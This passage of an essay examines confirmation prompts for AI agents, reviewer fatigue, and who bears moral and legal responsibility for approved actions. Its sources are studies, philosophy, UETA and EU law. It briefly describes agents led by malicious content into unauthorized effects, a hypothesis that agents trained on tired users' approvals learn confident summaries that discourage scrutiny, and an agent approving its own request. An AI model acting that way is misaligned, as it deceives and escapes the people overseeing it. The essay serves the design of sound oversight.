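| The user's original limit | "Summary totals only" | She forgets the limit or relies on the agent's version of it |
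| The exact action | Send this copy of report.csv to this auditor | She approves one file or recipient and the agent uses another |
| The combined effect | The auditor receives raw invoice rows | She doesn't connect the request with earlier steps |
| Evidence she can check | The file and the step that copied the rows | She has to trust a summary that may be wrong |

The prompt should show the user's own words, because a small change in wording can remove a limit the user set. If an agent shortened "summary totals only" to "send the invoice report", the unsafe request would seem to match what the user asked for. The details of the action should come from the software that will carry it out, just as the participant with the food order should have looked at the basket instead of the log. The software should check those details again if the file or recipient changes after approval.

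The right way to describe the effect depends on the action. For a command that changes files, the prompt could list those files, as in YoloFS. For a purchase, it should include choices the agent made without being told to, such as picking a smaller pack because it was cheapest. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found it useful to see the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors.

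This division of work makes sense because the user and the software have different information. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can't infer some of the facts needed to judge an action, such as a boundary the user never mentioned, because they aren't in her request. The user can't be expected to work out what a 20-part command will do or remember where every row in a file came from. The software can show her that information so she can decide whether the result is acceptable.

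A summary can also mislead the user. When Hossain and colleagues tested their recording software on 120 violations, it identified 107, missed seven and marked six as unknown. But every statement about the consequence was correct in the experiment with volunteers, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a false one. The higher confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found is a reason to worry that they wouldn't. The prompt should at least say when information is missing. "The source of this file is unknown" is more useful than a confident guess and much safer than leaving the source out.

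### Reading such prompts all day

An informative prompt protects the user only if she has time to read it. Wang and colleagues write that a single programming task can trigger dozens of prompts, and Zhong and colleagues describe users facing hundreds in a session. At the organised prompt's median of 33.2 seconds, 50 decisions would take about 28 minutes and 300 about two and three-quarter hours. The office manager might spend half an hour checking 50 payments she would otherwise have made herself, but a programmer is unlikely to spend a third of the working day approving commands.

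Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose the manager values her time at $30 an hour. The organised prompt takes 17 seconds longer than the short description, or about 14 cents of her time. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the organised prompt raises her catch rate by 31 percentage points, as in the experiment, the extra time is worthwhile when an unsafe action would lose more than about $460. If one in 100 is unsafe, the threshold is about $46. Both thresholds would be higher if she also refused more legitimate requests.

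These calculations ignore habituation, which would probably lower the catch rate. The volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so the experiment provides no evidence about a whole day of reading. Developers don't seem to review everything. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 developers interviewed in earlier research described spot-checking and relying on rules of thumb.

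People seem more willing to look closely at an occasional request. In Tang and colleagues' study, the supervisors often accepted the agent's choices without much thought, but almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. Examining an action doesn't guarantee the right decision, but the finding suggests saving detailed prompts for a few important moments.

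Software can remove many of the other prompts by acting on the evidence itself. If it can establish that report.csv contains raw rows and that the user prohibited sending them, it can block the message without asking her. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two agents, each in 120 runs with malicious content. Blocking reduced runs with an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. The agents also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120 each.

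In that test, the software blocked every uncertain case. This worked reasonably well when the software had a complete record of the agent's actions. When parts of the record were missing, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to the user instead, with an explanation of what is missing.

This could make the number of prompts manageable. In a separate test with 120 violations and 120 legitimate actions, the software was unsure about only eight, so a user would have had eight prompts to read. However, seven violations would have gone through without anyone seeing them, and five legitimate actions would have been wrongly blocked. With so few prompts, the manager could take the time to open the file and ask a colleague where it came from. If she couldn't find out, she could refuse to send it, since a late report to an auditor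 is easier to put right than a leak.

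## Does approval make the user responsible?

Suppose the manager approves sending a file she shouldn't have shared. Tom opens the March budget and reads her colleagues' salaries on the second sheet. The agent's log contains her name, the time and the word "Allow". Her colleagues are angry, her employer wants an explanation, and the agent's developer can reply that its software showed her a prompt first.

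### Four kinds of responsibility

The agent wouldn't have sent the file without her click, so she is causally responsible for the leak. That alone says little about how responsible she is in other ways, because the designer who left the second sheet off the card and the colleague who put salaries in a budget file also helped cause it. She is morally responsible if people can fairly blame her, and legally responsible if the law makes her pay, put things right or face punishment. The log is enough to make her formally accountable, which means being recorded or treated as the person who answers for an action, whether or not she could judge or control it.

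A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An employer might therefore have to pay for a leak even if nobody there deserved much blame.

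### What blame and consent require

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have enough control over it and enough knowledge of it. In one example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he doesn't seem blameworthy unless his ignorance was his own fault.

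Plausibly, John would be to blame only if he knew what he was doing, what made it wrong and what might result. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he could do something else. The manager knew that sharing salaries would be wrong and that she could click "Deny", but she thought she was only sending Tom a budget.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be responsible for a harm. Some think she must expect the specific kind of harm that occurs, while others think a general expectation of harm is enough. A user who knows that agents sometimes attach the wrong file would often meet the second standard but not the first. Philosophers also disagree about whether she must have this knowledge in mind when she acts. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems to be to blame. If only conscious thoughts counted, people could escape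 blame by not thinking about what they were doing.

The control condition also requires more than being free to choose either button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that the process behind a person's decision must respond to reasons and be her own. If a user would have clicked "Allow" whatever the card showed, her click wasn't a response to reasons.

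Medical ethicists usually consider a patient's consent valid only if she has the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. The manager lacked the information about the second sheet. The Windows Vista users who couldn't explain why they were seeing a prompt lacked understanding. Staff may not be agreeing voluntarily if their employer requires them to use an agent and penalises them for slowing it down.

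People can be to blame for what they approve even when their consent isn't valid. Someone who releases her colleagues' records by signing a form she hasn't read hasn't given informed consent, but she may well be at fault for signing. Even valid consent doesn't transfer all the blame to the person who gives it. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts its known risks but not the surgeon's carelessness, and a user who approves a $300 payment hasn't agreed to let the agent send it twice.

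### The case for holding users responsible

The user chose to delegate the work, and she benefits from the time it saves. The prompt also gave her a chance to refuse, which her colleagues never had. Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports this argument with the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the result is random, so she can't blame the coin. A user who knows her agent makes mistakes is in a similar position when she lets it choose a file. The comparison is weaker if the developer has led the user to overestimate the agent's reliability, because the person tossing the coin has not been misled about how it works.

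Not reading the prompt may be a fault in itself. The philosopher Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for something a person does, or fails to do, that leaves them ignorant of the wrong they go on to commit. John, for example, might have thrown away the treadmill's instructions or ignored a warning sign above the button. A confirmation card is like that sign. If the card had mentioned the salaries and the manager had clicked without reading it, her ignorance would be a poor excuse.

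There is less agreement about when such ignorance is blameworthy. In *Ethics of ignorance*, Wieland (2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists blame people for their ignorance only if they were aware that they should have informed themselves better. Attributionists blame them whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Volitionists would blame a manager who thinks "I ought to open this attachment" and then doesn't bother. Attributionists would blame her if opening it never occurs to her because she doesn't care about her colleagues' privacy.

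A user who clicks out of habit may not fit either description. She cares about her colleagues, but it doesn't occur to her to look more closely at this card. Volitionists would probably excuse her, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that their position could also excuse a great deal of ordinary wrongdoing, because it implies that failing to find something out is blameworthy only if the failure is a knowing one. Other philosophers ask whether a person could reasonably have become aware of the danger. This test seems closest to how people judge each other's carelessness. It also makes the answer depend partly on psychology, because it may be unreasonable to expect as much from someone reading her sixtieth prompt as from someone reading her first.

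### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A person who lacked control or knowledge when something went wrong may still be responsible because of what she did earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this "tracing" responsibility back to an earlier time when she had both. The usual example is a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

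Tracing matters for agents because many harmful actions happen without a prompt. Suppose the manager clicks "always allow" for payments to a supplier in March, and in November the agent pays a false invoice sent from the supplier's hacked account. She made no decision in November, so any blame she bears has to rest on her click in March. The same argument can apply to a careless click. If she was too tired to read the sixtieth card, the blame may rest on her decision earlier that morning to get through the whole pile without a break.

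The argument works for the drunk driver because everyone knows what alcohol does. Manuel Vargas objects that in many supposed cases of tracing, the person couldn't have known enough at the earlier time either. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that examining the knowledge condition more closely makes this problem much less serious. One possible reply is that the person needs only a general idea of the danger. The manager didn't have to foresee a hacked account in March, as long as she could foresee that the rule might let a bad payment through.

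Blame for a careless rule may not need tracing. *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* explores whether recklessness or negligence can explain blame for culpable ignorance instead. On this approach, setting a rule that lets an agent pay anyone any amount is careless at the time, just as leaving an office unlocked overnight is careless whether or not a thief comes. The manager was therefore careless even before the November loss, which shows only how much harm the carelessness did.

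Tracing responsibility can also lead to someone other than the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a driver isn't to blame for a crash if another person tampered with his brakes or drugged his tea. They also say that a pilot should check that his aircraft will let him do his job, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. An agent's developer decides which buttons a prompt has and how clearly to explain them. If "Always allow" is a large button and "Allow once" is hidden in a menu, the developer is partly to blame for a careless permission.

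### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can be blamed for what an automated system did, despite having had only limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs blame and protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also ignored a clogging problem for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

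The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is a closer parallel to a confirmation prompt. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the stall warning stopped, then returned whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones.

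Elish explains that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard. A developer could apply the same reasoning to a prompt. If an agent proposes a harmful action and the user clicks "Allow" when asked, the developer could argue that the software worked as designed and only the user failed.

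The comparison has limits. A prompt can usually wait while the user opens a file or phones a supplier, whereas the pilots had only minutes. Many users also choose their own agent and can stop using it. Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Her article is about how the public assigns blame, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians had no way to tell that anything was wrong, and months of investigation had found the manufacturer at fault by the time newspapers covered the story. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. An agent's log makes it even easier to blame the user, because the user's approval can be found within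 minutes, while it may take weeks to find out why the agent proposed the action.

### When oversight protects the organisation

Governments also rely on human review, but Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that it often protects the wrong people. He examined 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of algorithms used in places such as courts and welfare agencies. He concludes from the evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. For example, police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in the United States often overrode algorithms that assess defendants, but tended to make the decisions worse.

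Green's second objection is that the policies make bad systems look safe and shift responsibility from the leaders who buy them to the staff who operate them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

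An agent's developer can likewise claim both that the agent is capable enough to do the work and that the user is responsible for checking it. Neither claim is false in itself, but a developer that expects users to catch mistakes should have evidence that they can. Green proposes a similar requirement for governments. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

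Green's argument fits personal agents less well than public ones. A defendant can't choose the algorithm a court uses, while the manager may have picked her agent and accepted its risks. If her employer picked it, she is more like Green's frontline staff. Green also cites some contrary evidence, a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the criticism to AI agents. They argue that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the abilities needed to do it, because the user practises the underlying work less and gets used to approving. They add that if a developer trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage a closer look, which would weaken oversight further.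 Their position paper reports no new experiment and doesn't demonstrate this training loop, and some of the research it cites on lost skills is preliminary.

Among other remedies, they propose that users record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation. The manager might write "party budget only, no staff data" before the agent shows her a file. This would make her less likely to accept the agent's choice just because she saw it first, and would leave a record of what she intended. For high-stakes actions, they suggest that the prompt also include a question, such as what assumption her approval rests on. She might answer that she assumes the file has only one sheet, which would remind her to check. But if she had to answer 50 times a day, she would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

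Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who oversees an agent shouldn't benefit from approving its output. The user of a personal agent always benefits, since she wants the job done. An employer could have a second person review large payments, but someone using an agent at home usually has nobody to ask.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions, tracking and tracing, for people to be properly in control of an automated system. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but intended the account to apply more widely.

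Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that its behavior would change if they did. One system that failed this condition was an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. An agent that checks only whether a recipient is on an approved list has a similar defect. It would send Tom the party budget, as the manager wants, but it would also send him the salaries.

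The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position both to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may justly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both parts. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

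This could easily happen with a confirmation prompt. The developer knows that the card doesn't list a spreadsheet's hidden or extra sheets, but assumes the user will check for them. The user, who knows she will have to answer for what she sends, assumes the card shows anything important. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty to make systems reasonably easy for users to inspect. Listing the sheets on the card could be enough here.

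### Three users and what the developer owes them

Suppose a manager has approved 59 harmless requests this morning. The sixtieth is a $4,000 payment to a supplier's new bank account, and she clicks "Allow" without noticing that the account has changed. The confirmation prompt showed the change, she knew that payments can go wrong, and she could have taken a break. Even if the click was a reflex, it can be traced to her decision to carry on.

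But the developer could foresee the mistake better than the manager could. In Anthropic's trial, testers who had answered 50 or more prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. If 10,000 users of an agent each faced one dangerous request after that many prompts and did equally badly, about 9,500 would approve it. The developer could predict this harm without knowing which users would make the mistake, while each user could reasonably think she was careful enough. The manager deserves some blame, because a large payment to a new account is worth checking, but less than if this had been the only prompt of the day. The developer owes her fewer prompts, and one for this payment that stands out from the rest. If her employer set the pace, the employer also owes her breaks or someone to share the work with, both of which Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

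The second user is a programmer who, in the middle of a task, allowed the agent to run all Python commands, as many of Claude Code's users have done. A week later, the agent runs a Python script that deletes a colleague's data. He knows that Python can delete files, so he had the general knowledge that tracing requires, and it's fair to blame him for giving such a broad permission on a shared machine. An office worker who clicked the same button to dismiss a prompt might have had no idea what Python could do, and the argument from tracing is much weaker for her.

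The developer owes both of them a plain description of what the rule allows, such as "The agent will be able to change or delete any file you can, without asking". It should also offer a narrower choice at the same moment and make the rule easy to find and withdraw later. If the permission came from a default that the user never chose, the company that set it is mainly responsible.

The third user is the manager who sent Tom the salaries. She read the whole card, which listed the recipient and the file name but not the second sheet. She lacked only knowledge, and would have clicked "Deny" if she had known. Whether she is to blame for not knowing depends on how easily she could have found out. If the card linked to the file, and she knew that finance often keeps salaries in its budgets, she should have opened it. If there was no link and no reason for suspicion, she did all anyone could ask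 of her, and blaming her would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

Even if she is blameless, she will probably feel that she should tell her colleagues and ask Tom to delete the file, and she would be right, because people often have a duty to help repair harm they caused innocently. The developer owes her the missing fact or, if the software couldn't read the whole file, a statement saying so. It also owes her a fair account of the incident afterward. An account that said she approved the transfer but left out what the card had failed to show would be true but misleading.

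### Contracts made by an agent

The law can bind users to a program's actions without first settling whether they are to blame. Every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. According to its introductory note, such a program's actions bind the person who uses it, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. The official comments treat the program as a tool with no will of its own, but allow that courts may have to reconsider if programs become able to act autonomously.

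Section 14 applies this to contracts. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed, as quoted in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. A purchase can therefore bind the user without a confirmation prompt. However, the Act does not cover all of contract law and leaves questions such as mistake to other rules.

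Section 10, as enacted in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, lets an individual undo the effect of an error she made in dealing with another person's electronic agent if that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Once she learns of the error, she must promptly notify the other side and take reasonable steps to return what she received. She also must not have used or benefited from it.

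Suppose the manager orders napkins from a shop's website and types 1,000 instead of 100, and the site accepts the order without showing her a summary. She can probably cancel under section 10. If the site had shown her the quantity and asked her to confirm, she would lose this right, even if she clicked without reading. The rule requires only that she have a chance to correct the mistake, so a confirmation page protects the shop as well as the customer.

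The section helps less when the user's own agent makes the mistake. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and whose agent orders 101 two-packs. The user didn't make this error herself; her own agent did. The Arizona State Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* uses the same limited wording, an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". She could argue that her tool's mistake counts as her own, but the shop could reply that its checkout page gave the tool a chance to correct the order.

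Another part of section 10 applies when parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows it, and the other would have caught the error by doing the same, the party that followed it may undo the result. Proskauer suggests that having a person confirm an agent's transaction could be such a procedure. In that case, a user who had agreed with a supplier to confirm every order, but let her agent skip the confirmation, could not use this rule to undo a mistaken order.

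She might try to recover the money from the agent's developer instead. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the developer's terms of service. It notes that the terms for early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover certain claims against the company. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, but a user who had approved the order would presumably have a weaker case than one whose agent never asked for approval.

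### European rules on oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or reverse it. An "Allow" button alone wouldn't meet this standard. But Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules rarely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

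These duties don't apply yet. According to *The National Law Review*, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The duties also don't cover most of what the manager does. An agent that screens job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but one that emails a budget to a caterer generally wouldn't.

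Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects the person a decision is about. With some exceptions, it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. If an agent rejects job applicants and a manager clicks "Allow" on each rejection, the restriction may depend on whether her click makes the decision partly human.

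Under guidance that European data protection authorities issued in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. Green reports that, under this guidance and similar advice from the British regulator, a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. A manager who approved 300 rejections in ten minutes would therefore probably not satisfy Article 22, even if the log recorded a human approval for each one.

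Like a high approval rate, though, frequent agreement by itself is weak evidence of careless review. Green adds that requiring people to disagree more often wouldn't help if their disagreements tend to be wrong. An employer would do better to test whether its reviewers notice planted errors and whether they have enough time to open each application.

### What a signed approval proves

In all these disputes, someone has to establish what the user approved, and a digital signature can help. When the user approves a payment, her device uses a secret key stored on it to compute a signature from the exact details, such as the payee, the amount and the time limit. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of those details has changed. Agent payment protocols, which are shared technical rules for purchases by agents, can use these signatures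 to let a shop or bank verify what the user authorized.

A valid signature is good evidence that the user's key signed the details of the action and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that she was holding the phone. A fingerprint or face scan makes it more likely that she was, but Tsipursky points out in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that identifying a person doesn't establish what she saw or agreed to. In his example, an employee approves an agent's purchase of machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address, so the purchase is no longer the one she approved.

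Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* warns that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click "approve" itself. For riskier requests, it recommends a step the agent can't perform, such as tapping a physical security key or passing a face scan that checks for a live person. It also recommends that each approval cover a single action and expire if unused. An approval that stayed valid all afternoon could authorize a second payment the user never considered.

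Even a perfect signature can't prove that the user read the details, understood them or had the right to approve them. The finance director's rule about outside budgets applies whether or not the manager signs. A signature also can't prove that the screen displayed the details the device signed, unless the software kept a reliable record of the display. A signed approval is therefore strong evidence for formal accountability, but it leaves open most questions about blame and valid consent.

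A signed record can also protect the user. If she signed a limit of $100 for a pair of shoes and the agent bought a pair for £250, the record would show that she never authorized the purchase. In the manager's case, a signed copy of the card would prove that she approved sending the file to Tom, but also that the card didn't mention the second sheet.
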